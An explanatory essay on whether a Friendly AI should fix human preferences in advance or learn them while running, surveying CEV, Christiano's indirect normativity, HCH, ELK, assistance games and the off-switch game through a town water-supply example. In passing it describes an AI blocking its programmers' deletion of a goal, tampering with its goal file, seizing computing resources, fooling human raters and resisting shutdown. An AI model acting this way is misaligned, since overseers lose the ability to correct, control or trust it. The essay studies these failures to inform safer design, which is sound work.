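# Must a Friendly AI observe humans while it runs, or can it carry a fixed model of their preferences from the start?

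## What can be settled before launch and what can be left until later

A Friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence whose actions reliably serve human values. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he applied it to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including one far beyond human ability. He used it to describe outward behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, whatever machinery produces it. He ruled out designs that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false.

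Designers could give the AI all its information about people before launch (at design time), or they could build it to keep learning about people while it acts (at run time). Suppose a town hands its water supply to an AI, which controls the reservoir, pumps, treatment works and prices and has to run them for the residents. The AI must know some things about the residents on the day it starts, but it might be able to learn others later.

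### What people say, what they do and what they would want

One way to give an AI a goal is with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The AI then tries to make that number large. The water AI's rule might add points for pressure at the tap and subtract points for cost. Writing a good rule is harder than it looks. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a "Golem Genie" that will take one consistent set of moral principles and enforce it throughout the universe until the end of time, without revision. If the principles require maximising pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. An equally powerful machine told to minimise suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly.

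Muehlhauser and Helm think that telling the machine to satisfy people's desires could go wrong too, though it sounds safer. Each person's preferences are partly inconsistent, and people's wishes often conflict with each other. In the town, some residents want long showers and others want a full river to fish in. The easiest way to satisfy everybody may be to alter the residents until they want neither. These are thought experiments, and the genie's literal-mindedness is an assumption, so a machine that read instructions sensibly might avoid some of these problems. But the conflicts between desires would remain even if the AI understood every resident perfectly.

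Taking people's wishes as they stand is also a problem because people may lack relevant facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The residents could be in Fred's position. Suppose they vote to keep their old pipes, and go on drinking from them, because nobody knows that the pipes leach lead. Their votes and behaviour both favour keeping the pipes, but their reflective preferences, meaning what they would want after fuller information and careful thought, do not.

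Coherent extrapolated volition, usually shortened to CEV, is Yudkowsky's attempt to say what this would mean for humanity as a whole. Its conditions are easier to follow in the town:

- If the residents knew more, they would know about the lead.
- If they thought faster, those now campaigning for a new dam might see that mending leaks would save as much water. Yudkowsky counts thinking better as well as thinking for longer.
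- If they were more the people they wished they were, a man who wants his neighbour's supply cut, and calls it conservation, would drop the demand once he saw that it came from a hatred he himself condemns.
- If they had "grown up farther together", they would have argued with and influenced one another. The extrapolation should not treat each resident as if he had done his thinking alone in a padded cell.

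The AI then looks for agreement among the extrapolated wishes. It considers how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and settled preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of trouble: spread (how unpredictable the result is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself), and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now). When spread and muddle grow too large, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess.

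CEV is the standard example of a goal built on reflective preferences, but Yudkowsky wrote that his essay on it described what he wanted, not how to do it. He also allowed that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent in this sense. Muehlhauser and Helm end by recommending "ideal preference" theories, the family that includes CEV, as a promising approach.

### Four things that designers can fix or leave open

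Putting human preferences into an AI before launch can mean supplying a finished list or function of what people prefer, supplying only a definition of what counts as a human preference, or supplying data about actual people. Designers also have to decide who, if anyone, keeps the authority to correct the AI once it is running.

Yudkowsky's essay separates the definition from the evidence. He uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that extrapolates a person's volition, and he treats knowledge about the person, such as a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind, as input to it. He wrote that the aim is to pose the question so that approximating its answer is a matter of simple fact. Designers could therefore fix what "the residents' reflective preferences" means without knowing what those preferences are, just as a surveyor can define the deepest point of a reservoir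 before anyone has measured its depth.

There are five possible designs. In one, the designers fix the answer before launch, and the AI has no further use for a definition or for evidence. In the other four, they leave the answer open and decide separately whether to fix the definition and whether to fix the evidence.

| Answer | Definition | Evidence | What the water AI has on its first day |
|---|---|---|---|
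| Fixed | Not needed | Not needed | A finished scoring rule for pressure, purity, price and river level |
| Open | Fixed | Fixed | The criterion "what residents would choose if well informed and after careful thought", and a closed archive of surveys, interviews and meter readings |
| Open | Fixed | Open | The same criterion and archive, plus live meter readings and perhaps a way to question residents |
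| Open | Open | Fixed | The closed archive, a provisional criterion, and a procedure for revising the criterion, for instance on whether future residents count |
| Open | Open | Open | The provisional criterion and the revising procedure, with live readings and residents' later arguments feeding both |

The researcher Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal defines preferences through a hypothetical process of human reflection. It fits the design in which the definition of preferences is fixed and the archive of evidence about them is closed before launch. In assistance games, an AI learns a person's goals as the two of them act, so it continues to gather evidence after launch.

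CEV comes closest to the bottom row, because its starting procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favour that. But Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so somebody has to write a first procedure precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complex questions. An open definition therefore still rests on something the designers fixed. The essay does not specify when the AI should collect evidence. However, where humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for the decision. To do that, the AI would need some way to learn what people decide.

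Under any of the five designs, the town council might keep the power to rewrite the water AI's goals, only the power to switch it off, or no power at all. For CEV, Yudkowsky's rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could halt the project, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no, but they could not adjust the result to their taste. At some point they would set the AI irrevocably in motion and give up any special role. People could still affect what it did afterwards, because their objections would be evidence of what they want. In the same way, the water AI could treat a resident's complaint as evidence even if neither residents nor the council could give it orders.

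Formal authority may also be of little use if the AI has reason to resist it. In the 2001 work, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers try to delete G3. The AI's future self will pursue all three goals if the AI blocks the change, but only G1 and G2 if it allows the change. Blocking the change serves its present goals better, so the AI blocks it. If G1 is clean water, G2 is steady pressure and G3 is keeping the ornamental fountains full, the council may be unable to turn off the fountains in a drought. Yudkowsky concedes exceptions, such as an AI that will be destroyed unless it gives way, though he adds that such an AI would do better still by cheating if it could. The argument assumes that the AI plans ahead and treats its current goals as correct by definition. Yudkowsky's remedy was to build an AI that does not treat its goals this way.

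### Copying values and pointing at people

He proposed that an AI should treat the contents of its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which he called "external reference semantics". This changes what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose the water AI has a file headed "what the residents want".

If the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever the file contains, it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easy to satisfy. If its goal is to satisfy the description the file contained at launch, rewriting the file does not help, but the AI will resist the engineers' attempts to correct mistakes in that description. Yudkowsky's preferred AI tries to achieve what the residents actually want and treats the file as its best current estimate of that. Editing the file does not change what the residents want, so the AI gains nothing by tampering with it, but it can learn from the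 engineers' corrections.

The later essay *Mirrors and Paintings*, which Yudkowsky published on 23 August 2008, applies the same contrast to CEV. According to a summary in the LessWrong forum thread *So you build the AI with a kind of forward reference*, the strategy is to teach a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them, since people are not smart enough to program morality accurately by hand. A painter has to put in every feature of a scene himself, while someone who hangs a mirror need not know what is in the room. Yudkowsky had already argued against specifying values by hand in 2004, when he wrote that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that there were 245, so a programmer who writes ten commandments transfers rough versions of ten drives and leaves out the other 235.

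Pointing an AI at humans still requires a rule for which people count and which facts about them matter. In the forum thread, one commenter objects that human behaviour is diverse, so it matters a great deal which humans the AI looks at. He suggests aiming it at violent people and telling it to tend not to do what they do. Another jokes in reply that everyone who ever committed genocide was also breathing. The AI would therefore need to know which of their behaviours to avoid. A rule that settles these questions is a definition, and the designers have to supply at least a first version of it.

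They also have to give the AI some way of reading the evidence. Yudkowsky works through a case in which an AI thinks it 90% likely that some action X is Friendly, and the programmers may comment. In the town, X might be lower water pressure at night. If X is Friendly, the programmers have an 80% chance of saying so. If it is not, they have a 1% chance of approving it by mistake. When the AI hears approval, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

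(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.86%.

If the programmers object to X, the AI becomes about 99.9% sure that X is not Friendly. If they say nothing, its confidence that X is Friendly rises to about 95%, because these programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones. Both updates depend on the AI's belief that the programmers are reliable informants, which a young AI gets from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity. He argues that it does no harm if the programmers really are reliable, but that it limits how far they can raise the AI's trust by vouching for themselves, since unreliable programmers would make the same claim.

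An AI that is unsure of its description of Friendliness has a reason to keep observing people. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually applies equally to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. It does affect the choice when one option would cut the AI off from further data about people, because the AI would then lose its chance to correct the description. In another of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI chooses correctly 90% of the time if it asks the programmers and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

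But this reason lasts only while more data could still change what the AI does. An AI with a pointer and a very rich archive might work out the residents' reflective preferences well enough from the archive alone. So a fixed definition allows observation at run time but doesn't require it. It does require evidence from some period, and whether evidence from before launch could ever be enough is a separate question. Constant updating also doesn't prove that an AI has a pointer. A water AI might raise or lower the weight of a goal each time a resident presses a button, and its makers might describe the weights as probabilities. Yudkowsky replies that calling a strength a probability "doesn't make it one". The system may simply be pursuing button presses.

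### Watching people and asking them

"Observing humans" also covers two activities. The water AI observes passively when it reads meters, listens to council debates or studies brain scans made by someone else. It interacts when it asks a resident a question, explains the lead problem and waits for a reaction, or tries out a new price for a month. Designers can also do either before launch. For example, five hundred interviews in the year before the AI starts are interaction at design time.

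In his 2001 work, Yudkowsky leans towards having the AI interact with humans while it runs. In a series of invented dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of them. One version of the AI readily accepts correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. A better version reasons that if it is right, waiting ten seconds will do very little harm, so it asks whether this is what the programmer meant and learns that it is not. Both AIs are willing to revise their goals, but only the one that asks first avoids the damage. An AI that could only watch humans could not have asked.

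By 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to talk with people much less, at least with the public. The young AI could still call a programmer when it got stuck, but he thought a working CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning. He worried that people would start consulting their extrapolated volitions when they should be inventing their own philosophies, and would end up with no other way of answering a moral question. Others were less comfortable with a silent AI, and a forum dispute in 2010 was about whether anyone could trust one that never needed to ask.

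## Defining human preferences completely in advance

In April 2012, two years after that dispute, Paul Christiano published *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which described a goal that an AI could in principle pursue without asking anyone questions. The paper gave a precise version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", an approach in which designers specify values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (Effective Altruism Forum topic page, *Indirect normativity*). CEV is another version of this approach, but Christiano tried to supply some of the mathematics that Yudkowsky had left for later.

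Christiano wrote that his proposal was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. It was only the first precise goal he knew of that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and not obviously bring about something terrible. When he introduced the essay on LessWrong, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He thought it worth writing anyway because people who face a possible catastrophe should focus on surviving it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time, who in his proposal is a simulated human.

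### From one person's brain to a number

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the core of the design. Suppose the town with the water AI chooses Ruth, a schoolteacher, as its subject.

1. Before launch, engineers collect high-resolution data about Ruth, such as detailed recordings of her brain and of how she responds to what she sees and hears.
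2. They define a mathematical model of her as the simplest system that would match the data. They do not have to find this system, only to say which one they mean.
3. They describe a hypothetical setting for the model. The simulated Ruth has a very long time to think, a great deal of computing power and the ability to make copies of herself, so she can do research, consult her copies and check their work.
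4. They define utility as the value that this process would eventually put out.
5. They build an AI that tries to make that value large. The AI does not run the process. It reasons about what the process would produce, as it would about any other unknown quantity.

Once the engineers have the data, they need nothing more from Ruth or anyone else and could launch the AI with that data fixed. If the design works, the data and the rules for using it already determine everything Ruth would conclude after centuries of thought.

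Christiano noted that the process would probably output a single number rather than a scoring rule for the AI to apply. Although the designers fix the number's calculation in advance, the AI could still raise the number if the simulated Ruth and her copies write a scoring rule themselves and apply it to a model of the outside world that includes the AI. If the AI is the kind that mends leaks, an accurate model will show it mending leaks, and the score will be higher.

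### How a definition can be exact when its value is unknown

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of Christiano's proposal, compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)". That number is defined as exactly as the number of primes below 30, which anyone can check is ten, but 2^(2^100) has about 4 × 10^29 digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it.

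Mathematicians can still estimate *n* using the prime number theorem, by which the number of primes below a large number *x* is close to *x* / ln *x*. Here ln *x* is 2^100 × ln 2, or about 8.8 × 10^29, so roughly one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers below *x* is prime. This estimate takes a minute with a calculator and is extremely accurate relative to the size of *n*, but it doesn't show whether *n* is odd or even.

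An AI with an exactly defined but unknown goal is in a similar position. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from his AI control blog, Christiano defines the utility of a possible world *w* as

U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

He then suggests scoring actions in the same way, so that the AI takes the action it expects this reflective judge to rate highest. Suppose the water AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the reflective Ruth would score mending the leaks at 10 and a 30% chance that she would score it at 4. The expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The AI thinks she would be equally likely to score a new dam at 14 or −10, which gives an expected score of 2. It therefore mends the leaks, even though it doesn't know what score she would give either action.

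Christiano adds that the judge need only be as wise as the AI for this purpose. If the dam has a distant benefit that Ruth would welcome, but the AI cannot foresee that she would, the benefit cannot affect the AI's choice anyway. He sets a much higher standard for a process that people would trust with the entire future.

The comparison with primes also shows a weakness in the proposal. Number theorists have a theorem that lets them skip the counting, but no known theorem predicts what a schoolteacher would want after centuries of reflection. The AI would have to rely on ordinary knowledge of Ruth and of people in general. That knowledge may be enough to tell it that she would not want the town poisoned. But it may be no help in predicting whether she would eventually give the fish in the river the same weight as the residents, and an AI with enough power might have to act on such questions.

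### Whether the data pick out the person

In a later exchange on LessWrong, someone objected that minds are fragile, so a small mistake in the simulation would produce something other than the person. Christiano thought this fragility helped, because if small mistakes lead to bad predictions, observations of the person will quickly rule out the mistaken models. For example, a model of Ruth with one faulty memory circuit would soon answer some recorded question differently than Ruth did.

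This is a good reply about sloppy copies, but it does not deal with a system that matches every recording and is still not Ruth. Christiano had written about such systems four months before the proposal, in a post whose subject was the use of simplicity to define people. Simplicity in this sense usually means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, considered several things that a short program might describe:

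- **The whole universe.** If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of Ruth's behaviour may consist largely of that description. The engineers would then have defined everything at once and isolated nothing about Ruth.
- **A powerful simulator.** Some agent with far greater resources might be simulating Ruth. It could reproduce her behaviour for as long as the recordings last, and then control what "Ruth" says when the AI's goal depends on it.
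- **A person who knows about the experiment.** The agent under study might work out that others are trying to predict it, and shape its answers for their benefit or its own.

More data would not help much against a simulator, because a simulator that can match a year of recordings can match ten years of them. The engineers also could not inspect the system they had defined, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity, or a more specific model of computation, might remove some of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

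The simulator is a speculative danger, and a definition that says more about what kind of physical object Ruth is might exclude it. But if the definition is wrong, the design gives the engineers no chance to correct it, because an AI that faithfully pursues what the simplest matching system wants has no reason to care that they meant Ruth.

In the exchange about fragile minds, Christiano said that later ideas had mostly superseded the brain model and that boxing up a person had never really been necessary. He now recommended using a rough description of a person only to reach an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", along with advice to ask people when the time comes. He thought this target was much less fragile than a full specification of anyone's values. The asking might happen inside a hypothetical simulation, so this approach did not by itself require contact with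 living people.

### Whether the simulated person would reflect well

Even if the data identify Ruth, the designers still have to decide how much of her to simulate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* takes hunger as an example. Leaving it out could help, because hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, but knowing what hunger is like is also part of what makes people care about others who suffer. A designer might compromise by letting the simulated Ruth get hungry but not letting her decide anything until she has eaten. Some people think best while walking, so she may also need legs and somewhere to go. On this view, each of these choices is ethical even though it is called engineering, and over hundreds of subjective years a small one could change the conclusion a great deal. The designers must also decide how long the simulation lasts, and nobody has trustworthy intuitions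 about that.

One possible defence is that details such as whether Ruth has legs hardly affect the result. The designers would not need to pick a length for the reflection if they let it continue until its conclusions stopped changing. The details would hardly matter if the true values were so evident that almost anyone who reflected for long enough would recognise them and move towards them. The essay considers this possible, but too uncertain to bet the future of sentient life on.

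The way people form moral views now gives some reason for doubt. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which concerns a rival design called MetaEthical.AI, a commenter praises Christiano's 2012 version for assuming less about the nature of ethics. The commenter also observes that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, especially the status contests they take part in. Some of these contests make people want to freeze their views against further reflection. Taking Ruth out of the town would remove her from its contests, but a society of thousands of her copies might well develop its own. And if her conclusions depend on the setting, the designers partly determine them by choosing it.

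The choice of whom to simulate also matters. A reader in 2012 pointed out that a village fool would presumably fail, and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Even if the subject were brilliant, one person's judgement would bind everyone else. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls such a person a "philosopher-sovereign" and suggests simulating many people and looking for agreement among them, which brings the design closer to CEV.

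The same essay raises the concern that a nearly right answer would not be good enough. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone tries hard to raise it. If the reflective Ruth settles on a utility function that matches the correct one in ordinary circumstances, a very capable AI may find extraordinary circumstances where they differ. She might give the right weight to clean water and steady pressure but leave out a small liberty she never imagined losing. This objection applies to any AI that strongly optimizes a fixed score, but it is more serious here because the design gives living people no way to point out the omission unless the simulated Ruth thought to provide one.

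### Estimating the answer without computing it

Some readers in 2012 found the design absurd. One compared it to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon to work on the problem. He thought researchers should solve the problem themselves instead of handing it to imaginary people on imaginary hardware. Another reader replied that the design did not need the hardware. A programmer could give the goal "follow the utility function that program X would output if given enough time" to an AI that starts on a weak computer, because the AI only has to reason about what X is likely to produce.

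The objector's side replied that even if the AI didn't have to run X in principle, it might find no other way to learn the result in practice. In that case it might "eat the universe" to get enough computing power. Someone joked that it might eat the people as well, because their minds would be useful in the calculation.

How likely this is depends on what the AI understands before it starts. Suppose the water AI already has a rough idea of what Ruth values. It will expect her to object strongly if it dismantles the town to find out what she wants. The calculation would defeat its own purpose, so the AI has a reason to hold back. An AI without even this rough idea has no such reason, and might treat getting more computing power as the sensible first step. The danger is therefore greatest early on, when the AI is strong enough to seize resources but still knows little about people. A rich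 archive would help, as would a limit on resources, although the designers would also have to specify that limit correctly in advance.

Christiano hoped that estimating the process's output would not be too hard. People can reason about what it would produce, so an AI as clever as people should be able to as well. He suggested that the AI might realise it can learn how the definition behaves by watching people or asking them. It would need only a rough understanding of what is going on in the definition, though he conceded that this assumes the process works for the reasons its designers believe.

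His suggestion brings contact with people back into a design meant to do without it, but as a source of evidence. The living Ruth is good evidence about the simulated Ruth, and asking her about the dam takes much less computation than simulating centuries of thought. The AI gains nothing by bullying her into the answer it would like, because the number depends on the Ruth in the sealed file. The goal would still be well defined even if every resident refused to speak to the AI.

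Christiano was less sure that an AI could connect the mathematics to the world. To learn about a mathematical definition by watching people, the AI must believe that those people are related to the definition. He considered an AI that treats its surroundings as a random draw from all the worlds a computer could generate, with simpler worlds more likely. Such an AI might conclude that it lives in a simulation, suspect the simulator of perverse motives, and interpret everything it observes accordingly. One reader proposed letting the hypothetical person decide which assumptions the AI should make about the world. Another answered that the AI needs some working principles from the start, good enough to last until better ones replace them.

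### Keeping the AI out of the calculation

The most difficult exchange in 2012 was about whether the AI could influence the simulated person. The AI cannot send a message into a hypothetical situation. But the simulated Ruth has a vast computer and good reason to wonder what the AI will do with her answer, so she may build a model of it. If the model is accurate, the AI's dispositions affect what she sees, which may affect the goal she writes. For example, if her model shows the AI ruining the river unless she gives it a goal that is trivial to satisfy, she might give in. The reader who raised this worry came to think it was a strong argument against all indirect normativity, whether the person outputs a number, a rule or anything else.

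The reply was that the AI cannot control a process that takes no input from it, so the hypothetical process should produce its result without any input from the AI. This reverses the usual picture of an AI locked in a box, because the people are inside and must keep the AI out. The simulated researchers must also avoid building a copy of the outside AI, but according to the reply this is no additional problem, because they would have to avoid building any dangerous AI anyway.

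But the process must eventually consider the AI if it is to score what the AI does, because someone inside the process has to describe the outside world, which includes the AI. In the discussion, readers said the AI should affect the final score, as a pupil's work affects his mark, but should not affect the researchers while they decide how to score it. One reader interpreted Christiano as treating this separation only as a safety rule, which the researchers might relax once they knew enough to model the AI without falling under its influence. The no-input rule therefore protects the start of the reflection, after which the simulated people must rely on their own good judgement to protect it.

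A later LessWrong post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, reported a new argument against Christiano's approach and said that Christiano had agreed it was serious. The post left out the argument itself because it drew on a thought experiment banned on the forum, but the replies discussed blackmail and bargaining. Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's approach was on the right track, but he did not accept that it was especially vulnerable to blackmail. He argued that a distant agent could use threats to take over many kinds of AI, however their designers had specified the goal, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an AI that was safe from this.

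Another commenter defended the simulated researchers. He argued that they could notice any danger that people can notice today, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they were ready. He thought it more likely that the outer AI would lose such a bargain and abandon the goal, if its designers had given it a faulty theory of how to make decisions. The defence is reasonable, but it works only if the researchers notice the danger before they model anyone who could exploit it.

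### Later versions

Christiano's next precise candidate dropped the long stay in a simulated room. In *Humans consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers her own questions exactly as she would. The person the machine imitates has such a machine too, and so on without end. Ruth could split "Should the town build a dam?" into a question about floods and a question about farms, and each imitated Ruth could split her own question again. Christiano calls HCH the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment" available at the time, but also pretty problematic. It replaces one long reflection with many short ones, so nobody has to stay sane for centuries, but each imitated Ruth has the real Ruth's blind spots.

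Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses a real interval of time. Before launch, a person receives a piece of data as a question and later stores another as the answer. The AI's goal refers to what the person would have stored if the question had been different. An answer can call for further questions, so a chain of short intervals can stand in for a long reflection. Because the person and her surroundings are real, the designers avoid some of the choices about hunger and legs. But they still need a mathematical way to locate the two pieces of data in the world and to define what it means to replace one question with another. This problem is similar to picking out Ruth from her recordings.

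The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, moved further from the 2012 design in its December 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is mainly about getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. For example, a camera may show happy residents when actors have replaced the real ones, and the AI may know this when its overseers do not. ARC then asks how people could turn honest answers to fairly simple questions into a goal for a powerful AI.

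It does so with a chain of delegates. Today's Ruth cannot judge the far future, but she can compare two possible Ruths of tomorrow. If one had breakfast and the other woke up to dry taps, she will probably prefer to trust the first. The AI finds her favourite delegate, H1, among all the futures it is considering. It then predicts whom H1 would choose, which gives H2, and continues until it reaches a final delegate, H_limit. It chooses its present action by predicting how much H_limit would like each option. Each judgement concerns only the next step, and understanding of larger questions builds up along the chain. If outcomes depend on chance, the AI would choose probability distributions over delegates, and the report leaves open how to combine their judgements.

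Christiano later explained why he had changed the definition. The 2012 version was in effect a program that would output the utility after running for a very long time, and it was unclear whether an AI able to gain power could also reason about such an abstract object. He also worried, to a lesser extent, that people in a strange hypothetical setting might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new version requires easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. The people in it live in the real world, protected by their AI. Ideally, none of them could ever discover from their surroundings that they existed only as part of a calculation.

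This version needs much less foresight, because the AI does not have to know what distant delegates will want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes that the AI keep people safe, acquire "flexible influence" on their behalf and use it once they have worked out what they want. The plan assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, that people are reasonable, and that they accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them. It also assumes that an AI can gather influence for people without endangering them, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Small errors could add up along the chain of delegates. The paper compares this to ordinary life, in which each day's choices shape who a person will be tomorrow, and regards it as a risk people would run without AI too.

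In the discussion of the new definition, a reader asked whether the chain might lead to delegates in very unlikely worlds that an AI would have no reason to know anything about. Christiano answered that he wanted delegates as similar as possible to the people who will actually exist, and that the AI would reason about the delegates only abstractly. He had no full answer to another difficulty. If a future Ruth realises that the AI made a bad choice years earlier and reports it, the AI may choose a different action at the start, and she will never exist. She therefore has a reason to say that all is well, and the AI would lose the evidence it most needs.

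The delegation scheme still fixes a definition before launch, but it no longer relies on a sealed file. The people whose judgement counts go on living, learning and deciding while the AI looks after them, and it acts on the larger questions only after they have reached a view. ARC's shorter account of its plans, quoted in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, is even closer to everyday feedback. ARC would train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose, and use the AI's honest reports to help people judge actions they would otherwise misunderstand. A reader of that account worried that such a system could satisfy wants that people wish they did not have, such as a desire to hurt rivals. People who judge an AI's proposals as they arrive may have only an afternoon to deal with wants like these, while the simulated Ruth was supposed to have centuries.

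## Learning human preferences while acting

Before Christiano's 2012 proposal, Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) described an agent that keeps treating what it sees and does after launch as evidence about what it should want. Dewey wanted an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to collect a numerical reward. He objected that an AI can collect a great deal of reward without achieving what its designers value. The LessWrong page *Value learning* quotes his alternative, which gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for deciding how probable each one is.

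Let *h* stand for a complete history, meaning everything the AI does and observes from launch to the end of its run. The AI scores an action *a* as

value(*a*) = Σ_*h* P(*h* | past, *a*) × Σ_*U* P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

For each possible action *a*, the agent considers the futures that could follow and weights each by its likelihood. It scores each future with every candidate utility function *U*, weighting each score by how probable *U* would be given the evidence in that future. It then takes the action with the highest total.

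Suppose the water AI thinks it equally likely that residents care mostly about the river or mostly about cheap water. Leaving the river full scores 10 if they care about the river and 2 if they care about price, while pumping hard scores 0 and 8 respectively. If the AI has to choose now, leaving the river full has an expected score of 6 and pumping has an expected score of 4. But suppose it can run a survey that reveals which they care about and lowers the score by 1. It could then choose the better action in each case, for an expected score of (10 + 8)/2 − 1 = 8, so it runs the survey.

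The survey is worthwhile because the AI scores each future with the probabilities it would hold in that future. If it used its present 50–50 weights for every future, it would value the survey at (6 + 4)/2 − 1 = 4 and skip it. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong essay, makes the same point about a drone delivering a sandwich, which has to judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards.

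In Dewey's design, the designers write the rule P(*U* | *h*) before launch. The rule sets how probable each utility function *U* is given the AI's interaction history *h*, so the AI can still learn what to value while it runs. A poorly written rule might reward the AI for steering people's answers.

### How an assistance game works

Dewey's formula leaves the designers to say how human behaviour relates to human goals. An assistance game does this by including a person who knows the goal and acts on it. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 as the "hidden-goal" decision problem, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game with these parts:

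- a set of states *s* that the world can be in, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the present state and what both players do
- a set of actions for the human, *a*ᴴ, and another for the AI, *a*ᴿ
- a set of possible goals *θ*, and a starting distribution that gives the probability of each goal and first state
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which both players receive
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which can give later rewards less weight

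The human knows *θ*. The AI sees the state and everything both players have done, but never *θ* itself. Together they try to make this quantity large:

*J* = E[ Σ_*t* *γ*^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*_*t*, *a*ᴴ_*t*, *a*ᴿ_*t*; *θ*) ]

Here E means the expected value and *t* counts the time steps.

Suppose Ruth is laying a pipe across her field with the AI's help. Because her actions depend on *θ*, the AI can learn about *θ* by watching where she starts to dig. Asking her is also an action, and it is worth doing if her reply might change what the AI does next. Waiting gives her time to show more of what she wants before the AI does something it cannot undo. The designers don't have to separately instruct the AI to be curious or careful, because it can get more of the shared reward by behaving this way. Ruth also has a reason to teach it, perhaps by digging first at the spot that best shows the route.

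The definition assumes that Ruth already knows what she wants, which people often don't. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) instead studies simulated people who are still learning which options they like, as a diner might by trying new restaurants. Across 100,000 simulated runs, an assistant with the correct model of how people were learning helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. But an assistant that assumed they already knew their preferences and made only occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than without help.

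### What an AI loses when learning ends before it acts

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with the older practice of learning a reward function first and then acting on it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument that assistance combines learning and acting in a single policy. This allows useful behaviour to emerge, such as teaching by the human and active learning, in which the AI seeks out the information it needs.

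An AI that keeps learning while it acts can ask about choices its designers did not foresee. Suppose the town needs a new water main, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that residents want it beside the river and a 40% chance that they want it under the high street. The right route is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and both routes share their first kilometre. An AI that has finished learning chooses the river, for an expected value of 6. An AI that is still learning can ask the residents while it digs the shared kilometre, then take the right route. If asking reduces the value by 1, the expected value is 9. The designers could have asked about the route before launch only if they had known that the town would need a main.

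If the residents had already voted on the route, though, an AI with a fixed model would do just as well without having to ask them. Confining learning to a separate phase loses less when more of what matters is known by the end of that phase.

Developers commonly train chatbots in separate stages of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge a model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then they train the chatbot to score well with that reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions, because the chatbot learns to produce single answers that people rate highly. RLHF can also reward answers that fool the people rating them. In an assistance game, the AI gains nothing by fooling Ruth into approving a bad pipe, because the reward depends on what she wants, not on whether she approves.

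### The off-switch game

Learning at run time might also make an AI easier to stop. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the AI's uncertainty about what people want could remove this reason.

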